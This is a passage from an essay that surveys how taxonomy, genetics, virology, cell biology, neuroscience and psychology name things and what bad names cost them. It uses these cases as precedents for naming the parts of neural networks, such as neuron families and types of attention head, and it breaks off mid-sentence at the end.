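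The older code for bacteria and archaea, together called prokaryotes, requires a living pure culture as the type of each species. Most prokaryotes have never grown in pure culture, so nobody can give them a formal name under that code. Hedlund, Chuvochina and colleagues (2022), in *SeqCode*, estimate that uncultivated groups make up about 85% of prokaryotes' evolutionary diversity. Researchers referred to them by strings of letters and numbers or provisional names that had no priority. In 2020 the committee in charge of the older code rejected a proposal to accept DNA sequences as types. Supporters then wrote their own code, the SeqCode, which uses genome sequences as types and took effect in January 2022.

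One of their first examples was *Wolframiiraptor gerlachensis*, a microbe from a hot spring in Nevada that needs tungsten to grow. Researchers kept it alive at 80 °C, but only in a mixture with other microbes. They sequenced all the DNA in the mixture and used software to sort the fragments into separate genomes. They compared the microbe's genome with 77 related ones from other hot springs and marine vents, and grouped genomes that were more than 95% identical on average, which gave 11 species. For *W. gerlachensis* they designated one genome as the type and deposited it in GenBank, a public database, under a permanent accession number.

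A type genome reconstructed from a mixture must be more than 90% complete and less than 5% contaminated with other organisms' DNA. The *W. gerlachensis* genome is an estimated 98.06% complete, with 0.49% contamination. Authors normally enter a draft record before they submit their paper. Automated checks and a curator then look for synonyms, faulty Latin and poor genomes while these are still easy to fix. The name's priority dates from when the published paper's identifier enters the Registry. People can also register names that are already in the literature.

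The SeqCode, like the zoological and botanical codes, lets researchers decide the boundaries of species. Researchers had to defend their choice of a 95% threshold in peer review.

The SeqCode is the closest precedent for a type specimen in a neural network, because anyone can download an exact copy of the type. But a genome assembled from a mixture is a reconstruction, and the software can mistakenly join fragments from two organisms. The SeqCode therefore requires researchers to release the raw data for new work, and recommends that they compare several genomes from different samples. Researchers could save the weights of an attention head exactly, but a latent from a sparse autoencoder is more like an assembled genome, since training the autoencoder again may produce a different one.

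*Why and how to use the SeqCode* explains that names published under either code since 2022 compete for priority, so that each species has only one name even though two codes cover the same organisms. The older code's committee has a subcommittee on chlamydiae, bacteria that live only inside other cells. This subcommittee has accepted the SeqCode and recommends in *Use of gene sequences as type for naming prokaryotes* that researchers register uncultured species under it.

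The SeqCode has needed amendments, though. According to *Request for public discussion and ballot to amend SeqCode rules on priority*, it was unclear in the code's first year whether curators had the authority to correct misspelt names. Another concern is that the code gives too little recognition to cultures, which researchers often need in order to learn what a species does. In response, *Request for public discussion and ballot to add rules on paratypes* (Whitman, Sutcliffe and colleagues, 2026) proposed rules for paratypes, which are further specimens cited alongside the type.

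### Gene symbols and the Gene Ontology

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee chooses one symbol and one longer name for each human gene, usually after consulting researchers who work on it. Human genes have no type specimens, and the committee does not have to choose the earliest name. For example, the record HGNC:3430 describes a gene that is overactive in some breast cancers. Its approved symbol is ERBB2, but the record also lists HER2, the name most doctors use, as an alias, so a search for either name finds the same record.

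The committee can change a gene's symbol without changing its identifier, as it did for genes whose symbols spreadsheets were converting into dates. If two records turn out to describe the same gene, staff merge them, mark one record "symbol withdrawn" and point readers to the other. If they conclude that a gene does not exist, they mark its record "entry withdrawn".

Merging gene names is fairly easy because every gene has a position in a shared reference genome, so researchers can check whether two names refer to the same stretch of DNA. Separately trained neural networks have no such shared reference. The committee's approach would transfer well within one model, but a registry covering many models would first need another way to decide whether two parts match.

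The Gene Ontology classifies what genes do. Its consortium, started in 1998, maintains roughly 40,000 terms in three branches: the activity of a gene's product, the larger process it contributes to, and the part of the cell where it acts. Each term has a permanent number, a definition and links to broader terms. Curators record which terms apply to each gene, and each such record is called an annotation.

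One annotation concerns the yeast gene *PHO3*. In 1989 Kazuto Nosaka and colleagues published experiments on yeast in which this gene was defective. They proposed that the enzyme it encodes, an acid phosphatase, helps the cell take up thiamine (vitamin B1). A curator at the Saccharomyces Genome Database matched the finding to the term "acid phosphatase activity", GO:0003993. The curator also had to classify the evidence for the link, and chose the code IMP, "inferred from mutant phenotype". The record contains the gene's identifier, the term's number, a reference to the paper, the evidence code, the date and the name of the database that made the annotation.

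Other codes mark a direct laboratory assay (IDA) or an inference from a similar gene (ISS). Most annotations carry the code IEA, which means that software assigned them and no curator checked them individually. The codes describe the type of evidence, not its strength, since a mutant experiment can be done badly. Users can still exclude whole types of evidence they do not trust. In interpretability, the labels that Zhang and colleagues generated from the nearest vocabulary token would get a code like IEA, while a test that disabled a latent and measured the effect would get one like IMP.

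Gene Ontology editors never reuse the number of a retired term. When they merge two terms, the retired term's number becomes a second number for the surviving term. GO:0000004, once "biological process unknown", now leads to the general term "biological process". When editors drop a term without merging it, they mark it obsolete, usually explain why, and often suggest a replacement. Someone who reads an old paper can therefore still find out what its annotations meant.

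### A committee that rules on the classification

The International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses decides which viruses form a species, a judgement that researchers make themselves under the naming codes. Anyone can propose a new species or a change to an existing one. A study group of specialists reviews the proposal, the executive committee votes on it, and the wider membership ratifies the result. A virologist who disagrees can publish another classification, but it has no official standing.

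In February 2020, for instance, the study group for coronaviruses had to decide whether the virus that causes Covid-19 was a new species. It compared the virus's genome with those of known coronaviruses and placed it in the same species as the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak. This gave databases and laboratories a single classification to follow.

An official classification can also stay wrong for a long time. Virologists used to classify the viruses that infect bacteria by their tails, and the committee recognised three large families: those with long tails that contract, long tails that do not, and short tails. Genome comparisons showed that each family mixed unrelated lineages, but the committee did not abolish the families until 2022, years after the evidence had begun to accumulate. Virologists still use the old names informally to describe tail shape.

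This case supports both sides of the argument about central control. The committee corrected its mistake, and everyone could see when the change took effect, but until then the mistake had official backing. Early rulings in interpretability would carry the same risk, because the field is young and researchers may be grouping parts by superficial resemblance.

### The dispute over governing species lists

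In 2017 Stephen Garnett and Les Christidis argued in *Nature* for similar oversight of animal and plant classification. They said taxonomists' freedom to split and merge species was harming conservation, because laws and treaties treat species as fixed. They asked the International Union of Biological Sciences to create a process that would "restrict the freedom of taxonomic action", with subcommittees to review papers for compliance.

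Thomson, Pyle and colleagues (2018) replied in *Taxonomy based on science is necessary for global conservation*, which had more than 150 signatories. They objected that the proposal confused names with classification. They argued that a species is a hypothesis about nature, which scientists should test through research and peer review. They also argued that a supervisory body could come under pressure to lump or split species for political or commercial reasons.

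They also had practical objections. Taxonomists describe about 18,000 new species a year, and it was unclear who would review them, who would pay, and which definition of a species the reviewers would apply. (The virus committee recognised only about 15,000 species in total in 2024.) Thomson and colleagues also found little evidence of the harm. Garnett and Christidis had suggested that splitting a group draws extra money to it, but in the United States fishes received 61% of the government funding while making up 11% of the protected species. An earlier review had found no consistent effect of taxonomic changes on conservation.

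Garnett and Christidis replied in *Science-based taxonomy still needs better governance* (2018) that they wanted a process for deciding which published classifications go into the lists governments use, and did not want to stop anyone from publishing. This proposal was narrower than reviewing papers for compliance, and better. Officials have to use some list, and the choice was haphazard. The treaty on trade in endangered species (CITES), for example, still relied on a bird reference from 1975. Garnett and Christidis also warned that lawyers would impose a definition of species if taxonomists did not agree on one, and cited a petition asking the United States government to adopt a particular definition.

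Thomson and Pyle then joined Garnett and Christidis, who had made the original proposal, in writing *Principles for creating a single authoritative list of the world's species* (Garnett et al., 2020). The principles keep the governance of lists separate from the governance of names and leave taxonomists free to publish what they like. They also call for permanent archived versions, so that a law can refer to the list as it stood on a given date while the current list keeps changing.

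Lien, Banki and colleagues (2023) reported a subsequent survey in *Widespread support for a global species list with a formal governance system*. Of 1,134 respondents, 77% agreed that a single global list would be a net benefit, as did 73% of taxonomists. The survey spread through the professional networks of people already working on such a list, so respondents may have been unusually sympathetic, although the organisers also invited published critics. Lien and colleagues later describe the 77% as support for a governance system, which goes further than agreeing that a list would be useful. Respondents split almost evenly over whether an oversight body (40%) or an independent process (41%) should handle disputes. Under the working group's proposed model, the central body would set standards for how specialists compile the list for their own group, but would make no taxonomic decisions.

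Ornithologists have come closest to a single list. The paper *AviList* (2025) describes how their four competing global checklists could use the same name for different birds or different names for the same bird. Three of the four teams combined their work into AviList's *A Unified Global Checklist of the World's Birds* (2025), which covers 11,131 species, with yearly revisions planned. The fourth team, whose checklist CITES uses, chose not to join.

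Elsewhere, agreement is less consistent. In *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List*, Garnett, Johnston and colleagues (2026) asked the expert groups that assess extinction risk where they get their classifications. In 84% of the groups, the source differed from the one used by the Catalogue of Life, the largest general list, though different sources can still agree, as they do on marine turtles. In 14 groups, a single person made all the taxonomic decisions. Some groups accept new species quickly so that threatened ones can be protected before they disappear, while others wait for stronger evidence to avoid spending scarce money on doubtful species. Both policies are reasonable, so it is hard to see how one list could suit everybody.

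A list also has to outlast the people who run it. Species 2000, the organisation behind the Catalogue of Life, closed in May 2026 after 28 years, partly because Brexit had limited its access to funding. Before closing, it transferred the data and infrastructure to a new foundation in the Netherlands, according to *The closing of the Species 2000 Organisation* (DeWalt, Haeuser and Gray, 2026). The catalogue now has nearly 2.5 million accepted species names.

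### One name, several definitions

Even with a perfect registry of names, different authors can use one valid name for different groups. Taxonomists call this the taxon-concept problem. For example, some zoologists recognise a single species of African elephant, *Loxodonta africana*, while others classify forest elephants separately as *Loxodonta cyclotis* and keep *L. africana* for savanna elephants. The name *L. africana* is valid under both classifications because its type specimen is a savanna elephant.

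Suppose a rainforest survey reports 500 *L. africana*. The report is correct if African elephants are one species, but it names the wrong species if they are two. If a database adds these elephants to a savanna count that assumed two species, the total will fit neither classification, even though every name is spelt correctly and follows the rules of nomenclature.

The author's name that often follows a species name doesn't show which definition of the species is meant. In "*Loxodonta africana* (Blumenbach, 1797)", Blumenbach is the person who first published the species name, and both camps cite him. Careful database curators therefore add a second reference, to the work whose definition they follow, often after the abbreviation "sec." (from the Latin *secundum*, "according to"). They can then record whether two definitions cover the same animals, whether one includes the other, or whether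 they only overlap. Thomson and colleagues recommended that conservation laws cite definitions in this way, so that the laws' meaning would stay clear when the classification changed.

In *Measuring the Quality of Species List Contents*, Pape, Pyle and colleagues (2026) scored 16 lists from 0 to 5 on how well they handle such details. The median was 5 for naming the original author and for citing the work behind the accepted classification, but 0 for documenting changes between versions. The lists' maintainers helped score them and the sample was small, so the scores may overstate the quality of lists in general. The results suggest that a user can often find out which definition a list follows today, but not which one it followed five years ago.

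Researchers wouldn't need a committee or a registry to cite the paper whose definition of a term they are using. Readers who see only "induction head" can't tell whether the head must copy as well as attend to the right token. Writing "induction head, in the sense of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*" makes clear that it must do both.

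## Measured costs of bad names in other sciences

Researchers in several sciences have counted naming errors, and their studies suggest that bad names lead to four problems: people repeat work that somebody has already done, miss relevant papers, pool results that do not belong together, and treat a convenient category as a real thing. Interpretability could run into all four. However, most of the studies count errors, and few trace an error to a false conclusion.

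Some of the errors are misidentifications, which have little to do with nomenclature. When a botanist mistakes a plant for another species, a naming code cannot fix the error, because nothing is wrong with the name itself. A good list of synonyms will fix a naming error, such as labelling a correctly identified plant with an outdated synonym.

### Misnamed plants in tropical collections

Goodwin, Harris and colleagues (2015), in *Widespread mistaken identity in tropical plant collections*, traced the names given to about 4,500 specimens of *Aframomum*, a genus of African gingers, from 40 herbaria in 21 countries. Botanists who re-identify a specimen attach a new slip to it, so its earlier names stay on record. They compared these names with those in a monograph of the genus completed in 2014. Before the monograph, at least 58% of the specimens did not have the correct species name.

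That percentage combines errors of naming with errors of identification. The supplement separates them for the 1,779 specimens on which every slip has a date:

| Decade | Correct | Identified only to genus or family | Synonym of the correct name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–09 | 12% | 4% | 11% | 73% |
| 1950–59 | 12% | 31% | 14% | 44% |
| 1980–89 | 37% | 31% | 8% | 23% |
| 2000–09 | 42% | 32% | 8% | 18% |

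In the last full decade before the monograph, only 8% of the specimens were labelled with a synonym, the one problem that a registry could correct without anyone looking at the plant. Another 50% needed a botanist to examine them. Some wrong names were unavoidable because the species had not yet been described. J. Louis collected one such plant in 1938, and it went through three identifications before botanists described its species in 2014.

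The audit treats the monograph, which Harris co-wrote, as correct, although a later botanist may divide the species differently. A second test avoids this problem by comparing the names that herbaria give to duplicates, specimens from the same gathering. Goodwin and colleagues found 9,222 collections with duplicates among dipterocarps, a family of tropical trees. In 29.1% of them, the duplicates had different names. At least one name in each of these sets must be wrong, outdated or less precise, but the comparison cannot show which, and it misses duplicates that share the same mistake. The researchers matched records by collection number and year, so some matches may be false.

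They examined names in a third group, the morning glories (*Ipomoea*), using a global database. Of 560 names attached to 49,500 specimens from the Americas, 40% were synonyms and 16% were invalid, erroneous or unrecognised. These percentages count each name once, regardless of how many specimens carry it.

Goodwin and colleagues inferred from the three groups and the shortage of recent monographs that more than half of all tropical plant specimens probably have the wrong name. This extrapolates far from one closely studied genus. The inference is also hard to check because they did not publish their data, a complaint raised on the biodiversity blog iPhylo (2015).

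*A critical evaluation of the exotic bird collection of the Šariš Museum* found that 20.4% of specimens in this Slovak collection had a wrong identification or none, and a further 17% had a correct identification under an outdated name. Better nomenclature could therefore fix nearly half of the museum's errors but only about a seventh of those in *Aframomum*, which is harder to identify than birds.

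### Describing the same species twice

Some species names are duplicates that nobody has noticed yet. The palaeontologist John Alroy devised a way to estimate how many, called the flux ratio, and presented it in a 2001 conference abstract, *Skeletons in the Closet*. Taxonomists reject some accepted names each year and restore some rejected ones. If *x* is the yearly rate of rejection and *y* the yearly rate of restoration, the proportion of valid names should settle at

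*y* / (*x* + *y*)

Suppose taxonomists reject 1% of valid names and restore 1.5% of invalid ones each year. The formula puts the long-run share of valid names at 1.5 / (1 + 1.5), or 60%. With 600 valid names and 400 invalid ones, six names move in each direction every year, so the share stays the same.

Alroy applied the formula to about 5,200 names for North American fossil mammals. Taxonomists accepted 69% of them, but he estimated that at most 58% were valid, which would make counts of species about 19% too high. His full paper, *How many named species are valid?* (2002), gave higher figures. It estimated that 24–31% of the accepted names would eventually prove invalid, so that species counts were 32–44% too high. (If 24 of every 100 accepted names are invalid, a count of 100 represents 76 species, and 100 is 32% more than 76.)

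These forecasts assume that taxonomists will keep rejecting and restoring names at rates similar to those in the past. That is doubtful, because the share of valid names varies widely between periods and authors. In the 2001 analysis, estimated validity ranged from 26% for one productive taxonomist's names to 82% for another's. Solow and Benton, in *On the flux ratio method and the number of valid species names*, later corrected an error in the method, which is another reason to treat the percentages as approximate. Some names are also invalid because they rest on fossils too poor to identify, not because they are duplicates.

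Poulin and Presswell (2024), in *Nomenclatural stability and the longevity of helminth species names*, took 5,382 names of parasitic worms from a register of marine species and found that taxonomists no longer accept about a third of them. Most of the rejected names had changed only because someone moved the species to another genus, which is inconvenient for users but does not mean that anyone repeated work. About a third of the rejected names were synonyms, so taxonomists have so far found that roughly one in nine of the worms described as new species already had a name.

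Rejected names had lasted 28.8 years on average, and half had lasted 20 years or less. This average leaves out mistakes that nobody has found yet, so the true average is probably longer. The sample came mainly from the families with the most species, and other families may differ.

Synonym rates elsewhere vary widely. *Global Coordination and Standardisation in Marine Biodiversity*, a paper on the same register, collects earlier estimates that put synonyms at 37% of names for molluscs, 50% for marine fish and 7% to 80% for different groups of insects. None of these studies measured how long taxonomists spent describing known species or sorting out the resulting synonyms. The time spent on a single duplicate description may have ranged from an afternoon to a year of fieldwork.

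### Papers that a search misses

Synonyms also hide published work from people who search for only one name. Guala (2016), in *The Importance of Species Name Synonyms in Literature Searches*, measured this by searching four databases for 67,187 accepted species names, first alone and then together with their 139,207 known synonyms. The results for Scopus, the largest of the four, cover species that had at least one synonym and appeared in the database:

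| Group | Species for which synonyms found more records | Increase in records found |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 38.3% | 19.0% |
| Plants | 40.6% | 17.0% |
| Fungi | 41.3% | 1.2% |
| Bacteria | 87.7% | 31.8% |
| Archaea | 98.0% | 72.4% |

A biologist who searches for an animal only by its accepted name therefore has a substantial chance of missing records. The loss was much smaller in PLoS, a collection of open-access journals, where synonyms added records for 3.1% of the animals. Only about 17% of the accepted species names in Guala's source had a recorded synonym, so these figures do not describe a typical species.

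Guala did not check whether the extra records were useful. Many Scopus records include the titles in a paper's reference list, so some papers may have matched only because they cite an older paper with the synonym in its title. He assumed that more results are better, which is reasonable for a physician looking up a pathogen but less so for someone who already has too much to read.

Long lists of synonyms were unnecessary. The number of synonyms a species had was almost unrelated to the number of extra records found by searching for them (a correlation of 0.04). Two freshwater mussel species had about 300 synonyms each, but searching Scopus for the accepted name and one well-chosen synonym found as many records as searching for all of them. A registry meant to help people find papers could focus on the names that authors have often used.

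Medicinal plants have an average of nine synonyms each, according to *A review of issues of nomenclature and taxonomy of Hypericum perforatum L.*, which draws on a database at Kew, the botanic gardens in London. For 17% of the plants in the database, the references never used the accepted name. The review warns that researchers may repeat each other's work as a result, but it does not count any cases.

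Homonyms cause the opposite problem. *The use and limits of scientific names in biological informatics* gives the example of *Aotus*, which is both a genus of monkeys and a genus of legumes. A search for the name misses no relevant papers, but the searcher has to discard those about the other genus.

### Gene names that spreadsheets turn into dates

Software can corrupt a name even when it is unique and correct. Excel converts *SEPT2*, the symbol for the gene septin 2, to 2 September, and *MARCH1* to 1 March. Researchers first reported the problem in 2004. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) scanned the supplementary spreadsheets of papers published in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015, then opened every suspect file to confirm the error. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained damaged names.

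Many people read about this result, but it changed little. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) scanned genomics papers from 2014 to 2020 and found damaged gene names in 3,436 of 11,117 papers with gene lists, or 30.9%. The two percentages do not show that the problem grew, because the second study covered more journals and also looked for five-digit numbers, the form in which spreadsheets store dates. Within the second study, the rate rose only from 30.1% in 2014 to 31.4% in 2020.

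Neither study shows how much harm resulted. A paper counts as affected if even one name in a list of thousands is damaged, and the 2016 figures average about 24 damaged names per affected file. Critics have argued that such errors rarely change a paper's conclusions. Harm is more likely later, when someone merges the list with others. A name that has been turned into a date matches no gene, so the gene drops out of the combined data without warning.

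Readers can recover a damaged gene name if another column in the file identifies the gene, for example by a database number or a position on the genome. Of the 987 affected files that Ziemann and colleagues found, 821 had such a column and 166 did not. This is good evidence for publishing an identifier next to a name, although a badly designed identifier can fail in the same way. Excel turned the code 2310009E13 into 2.31E+13 because it parsed the E as scientific notation.

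The gene nomenclature committee responded by changing the vulnerable human symbols, so that *SEPT1* became *SEPTIN1* and *MARCH1* became *MARCHF1*. Abeysooriya and colleagues could not test the effect, because their sample ended as the change began. A small later check found that the errors continued. *Gene Updater* (2022), which presents a repair tool, examined files from 11 journals in June 2022 and found dates in 28 of the 81 files with gene names (34.6%). This is a percentage of files in one month, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier percentages of papers. Old symbols survive in old data, and in 2021 many other species still had vulnerable ones. The tool could not always restore the original name, because *MARC1* and *MARCH1* both become 1 March.

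### Results from the wrong cells

Biologists share cell lines, populations of cells that can keep dividing in the laboratory, under names such as HeLa. HeLa came from a patient's cervical cancer in 1951 and grows so vigorously that a few stray cells can take over another culture. By the 1970s it had replaced more than 40 supposedly different lines, according to *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* (2026). These included lines labeled "Chang liver" and "Intestine 407", so a scientist using them to compare liver with intestine could have been comparing two cultures of the same cervical cancer cells.

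Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, estimated how many papers relied on misidentified cell lines. They selected the 451 lines with no known genuine stock from a register of misidentified lines, then searched for papers that cited the original description of one of these lines or named one in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 32,755 papers, a little under 0.8% of the literature on cells, and other papers had cited them more than 500,000 times. The number of such papers published each year was still rising.

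When the two researchers checked random samples of the papers, 6.5% were false hits. They also missed many papers that mention a line only in the methods section, and they considered their total conservative. But the total counts papers that used the wrong cells, and many of those papers may still have reached the right conclusion. An experiment that can use any human cell will work about as well with HeLa. Citations are an even weaker measure of harm, since an author may cite a paper without relying on its results.

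In 1993, the developers of the cell line ALVA-31 described it as a new prostate cancer line, but in 2001 other researchers showed that it was identical to an existing line, PC-3. Horbach and Halffman found 20 later papers that used ALVA-31, and only two papers mentioned the problem. One research team repeated its ALVA-31 experiment in PC-3 to make sure that the result did not depend on the type of cell, and so mistook two tests of the same line for independent confirmations.

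Two names referred to the same cell line, but a naming code would not have prevented this, because the names were distinct and the papers spelled them correctly. Somebody had to compare the cells' DNA to discover that the lines were the same. Even after that finding was published, most later users of ALVA-31 did not mention it.

### Whether research resource identifiers help

Some journals now ask authors to give a Research Resource Identifier (RRID), a permanent code for a cell line, antibody, organism or piece of software. Twenty-five journals began doing this in February 2014, according to *A decade of GigaScience*. An author looks up the code on a website, which displays a warning if the cell line is on a list of problematic lines.

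In *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs*, Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2019) used software to find cell lines in the methods sections of about two million papers, and checked the names against the list of problematic lines. About 8.7% of the lines were problematic, compared with 3.3% (50 of 1,502) in 634 papers that gave RRIDs.

That gap probably overstates the effect of the identifiers. When the researchers counted only exact matches between names, the rate in the general literature fell to 5.1%, still above 3.3%. Authors who add a code may also be more careful with their cells. Journals that publish RRIDs had about the usual share of papers with problematic lines (17.1%, against 16.1% overall), so the choice of journal is an unlikely explanation, but authors within a journal may still differ. A trial that asked a random half of authors for RRIDs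 would answer the question, but this study was not randomized.

Babic and colleagues also checked each of the 50 problematic lines. One was a typing error. Thirteen were the same line, which is contaminated in some laboratories but available in genuine form, and 11 of those 13 papers clearly stated that the cells came from a stock centre. They concluded that only about ten of the 50 needed a closer look. If the same held for the general literature, most of its 8.7% would be harmless too.

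Getting authors to use the codes seems feasible. *Do organisms need an impact factor?* (2025) reviewed ten years of citations to five stock centres and found that authors changed how they cited organisms once the centres asked for RRIDs. But the codes can also have synonyms and homonyms, like the ambiguous names they are meant to replace. *Antibody characterization is critical to enhance reproducibility in biomedical research* (2024) points out that one antibody can have several RRIDs if several companies sell it, and that batches that behave differently can have the same RRID.

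Identifying the cells in a dish requires testing them. *Cell line authentication* (2022) reports on a journal that required DNA test results for human cell lines before it would send a manuscript to reviewers. Over three years, 747 manuscripts described 4,138 lines, and about 65% of the manuscripts arrived without valid documents. The journal's checks found 216 misidentified lines (5.2%). For 126 of these, no genuine stock is known to exist, so checking the name against a list of such lines would have been enough to flag them. The other 90 were harder to catch because they would not have been on that list. The true total was probably higher, since authors never supplied valid documents for about a quarter of the lines.

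### Experts who disagree about the same neurons

The audits so far depend on someone knowing the right answer. Javier DeFelipe and colleagues (2013) tested a set of names without a known right answer in *New insights into the classification and nomenclature of cortical GABAergic interneurons*. These interneurons are cells in the brain's cortex that mostly inhibit their neighbours, and anatomists have named them by shape for more than a century. On a website, 42 experts sorted the same 320 neurons into named types, such as chandelier, Martinotti, large basket, common basket or arcade cells. They also answered simpler questions about the axon, the fibre that carries the cell's output, such as whether it stayed within one layer of the cortex.

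The experts largely agreed on chandelier cells, whose axons end in vertical rows like candles, and on Martinotti cells, which send their axons up towards the surface of the brain. They often disagreed about arcade cells and about how to tell common basket cells from large ones. They all saw the same neurons, so differences between samples cannot explain the disagreement. Either the names meant different things to different people, or the pictures did not contain enough information to apply the names.

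This is the clearest measured example of treating a convenient category as a real thing. If one laboratory reports that large basket cells respond to a drug and another reports that they do not, the two may have studied different cells. A rule of priority would not help, because both laboratories already use the accepted name. But the experiment cannot show that basket cells are an artificial group, since experts may find it hard to recognise a real type from its shape alone. Agreement among experts would not prove that a type is real either, because people trained on the same textbook pictures could agree about a category with no other basis.

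Neuroscientists have since tried to base cell types on gene expression, meaning which genes are active in a cell and how strongly. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues measured this in 23,822 cells from two areas of the mouse cortex, and software grouped the cells into 133 types. Most of the types are named after marker genes. For example, "Pvalb Vipr2" corresponds to the chandelier cell. Martinotti cells, which the experts had found easy to recognise, fell into several types, so the anatomists' category was reliable but broader than the new ones.

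Grouping neurons by genes is also partly arbitrary, because the number of groups depends partly on how finely the software divides the data. Nathan Gouwens and colleagues (2020) checked the groups against other evidence. They recorded gene expression and electrical behaviour in more than 4,200 inhibitory neurons from the mouse visual cortex and reconstructed the shapes of 517. They settled on 28 types for which all three kinds of evidence agreed, roughly half as many as grouping by genes alone had produced. Some of the 28 types still graded into one another.

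In *Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain* (2020), Jeremy Miller and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle proposed giving each group of cells a permanent identifier tied to a particular version of a classification. The scheme stores familiar names such as "chandelier" separately as aliases. When a new dataset changes the groups, researchers can record how the old and new ones correspond instead of assuming that the old name still means the same thing. The scheme records disagreements about types, but researchers still have to resolve them.

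### One word for several constructs, and several words for one

Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy to assume that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy to assume that they differ because their names do. Both are hard to avoid in psychology because researchers cannot directly observe constructs such as anxiety or self-control. They measure them with questionnaires and have no specimen to re-examine.

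Depression scales are an example of jingle. Eiko Fried (2017) compared seven common scales, which together covered 52 different symptoms. The average overlap between two scales was 0.36, where 0 means no shared symptoms and 1 means identical lists. Forty per cent of the symptoms appeared in only one scale. A review that pools studies of "depression" may therefore combine measurements of different things, although scores on two scales can still correlate when their questions differ.

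Grit, or perseverance towards long-term goals, is a possible case of jangle. Marcus Credé and colleagues (2017) combined 88 samples totalling 66,807 people and found a correlation of 0.84 between grit and conscientiousness, a personality trait psychologists had studied for decades. This suggests that much of the research on grit studied an old trait under a new name. The two may still differ, and perseverance might be worth measuring separately if it predicts something that conscientiousness does not.

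Finding such cases by hand is slow. Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, used language models to look for them in thousands of questionnaire items and hundreds of scales. A model converts the wording of each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. Scales with the same label but dissimilar items are candidates for jingle, and scales with different labels but similar items are candidates for jangle.

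Wulff and Mata checked the method against people's answers and found that similarity in wording helped predict how strongly measures were related. They also used the embeddings to propose a classification with fewer constructs. The method can produce a list of questionable names without new data. But people may answer two similar questions differently, so psychologists would still need people's answers before merging two constructs.

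## Names now used for parts of neural networks

The first researchers to classify parts of a neural network on a large scale worked by inspection, like the anatomists who named brain cells by shape. In 2020 the team that had described curve detectors in InceptionV1 sorted the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families. For each neuron they looked at an image generated to activate it strongly, photographs that activated it, the weights leading into it and how the next layer used it. The project grew out of Chris Olah's wish to think at least briefly about every neuron. The team wrote long articles about some neurons but spent only a few minutes on many others.

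The team published the classification as five downloadable files, one for each layer. They compared their approach to Dmitri Mendeleev's, who supposedly found the periodic table by writing the elements on cards and rearranging them. They added that biologists had classified species before there was a theory of evolution to explain the groups. The team suspected that some of their families were real, but they considered many others "categories of convenience" or had little confidence in them.

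Mendeleev's table gained credibility because he used it to predict elements that chemists later discovered. The families could gain credibility in a similar way if researchers used them to predict what they would find in other image networks. The team reported that the same families seemed to recur across models, but left open how widely they recur and whether a different classification would be better.

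An automatic method, Net Dissect, names a neuron after the concept that best matches its activations. It matched one neuron in a network to cats, but on inspection the neuron seemed to detect whiskers pointing left. Names chosen by hand can also mislead. Triangle detectors in the same network respond to triangles, but later layers often seem to use them only to detect several edges at once or the outer boundary of an object, so the name describes what activates these neurons but gives little idea of their function.

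Most research has since moved to language models, and from single neurons to attention heads and directions. The 2020 families are now useful mainly as an example of how to publish a classification along with doubts about it.

### What a head must do to earn its name

An attention head has two parts. One determines which earlier positions the head takes information from, and the other determines what it writes to the current position. Some names for heads depend on only one of these parts, and others depend on how a head performs in a particular task.

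| Name | What qualifies a head | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | It attends mainly to the token just before the current one | Attention pattern |
| Induction head | It attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and, in some definitions, copies it | Behaviour on random tokens, or connection to a previous-token head |
| Name mover head | It copies the correct name in sentences about John and Mary | One task |
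| Successor head | It turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3" | Calculation from the weights |
| Retrieval head | It copies parts of a sentence hidden in a long text | One type of task |

The term "name mover" comes from Kevin Wang and colleagues, who in 2022 traced how GPT-2 Small supplies the missing name in the sentences about John and Mary. A name mover head attends to the correct name and copies it. The definition doesn't cover what the head does with other text. According to *HydraHead* (2026), their circuit of 26 heads in seven classes became the standard worked example of its type.

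Later studies have checked some of these heads. *Weights Read and Write Features* examined H3.0, one of the duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence. Removing a few components of the head's weights largely stopped it from doing so, which supports the name. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) scored the heads again and replaced one of the three original duplicate-token heads, L0H10, with L0H5, which had the highest score of all. Wang and colleagues may still have been right to include L0H10, since a head can matter in one circuit without having the highest score on a general test.

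In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) defined these heads with a test that doesn't require running the model on any text. They took tokens from eight ordered lists, including numbers, days, months and letters, and calculated what a head would output if it attended to each one. A head passes for "Monday" if it favours "Tuesday" over every other day, and it counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, but called them polysemantic because they also have other functions.

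The successor test does not measure where a head attends, and many tests for induction heads do not measure what a head writes, so one head could pass both. A head can therefore have several names, unlike an animal, which belongs to only one species in any given classification.

The term "retrieval head" has already begun to take on different meanings. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. They scored each head by the share of the sentence's tokens that it copied into the answer, so a head that copied nine of ten tokens scored 0.9. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score across about 600 tests per model was above 0.1. In the models tested, 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold. Disabling the top 50 badly damaged the models' ability to find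 the sentence, while disabling 50 random heads did much less damage.

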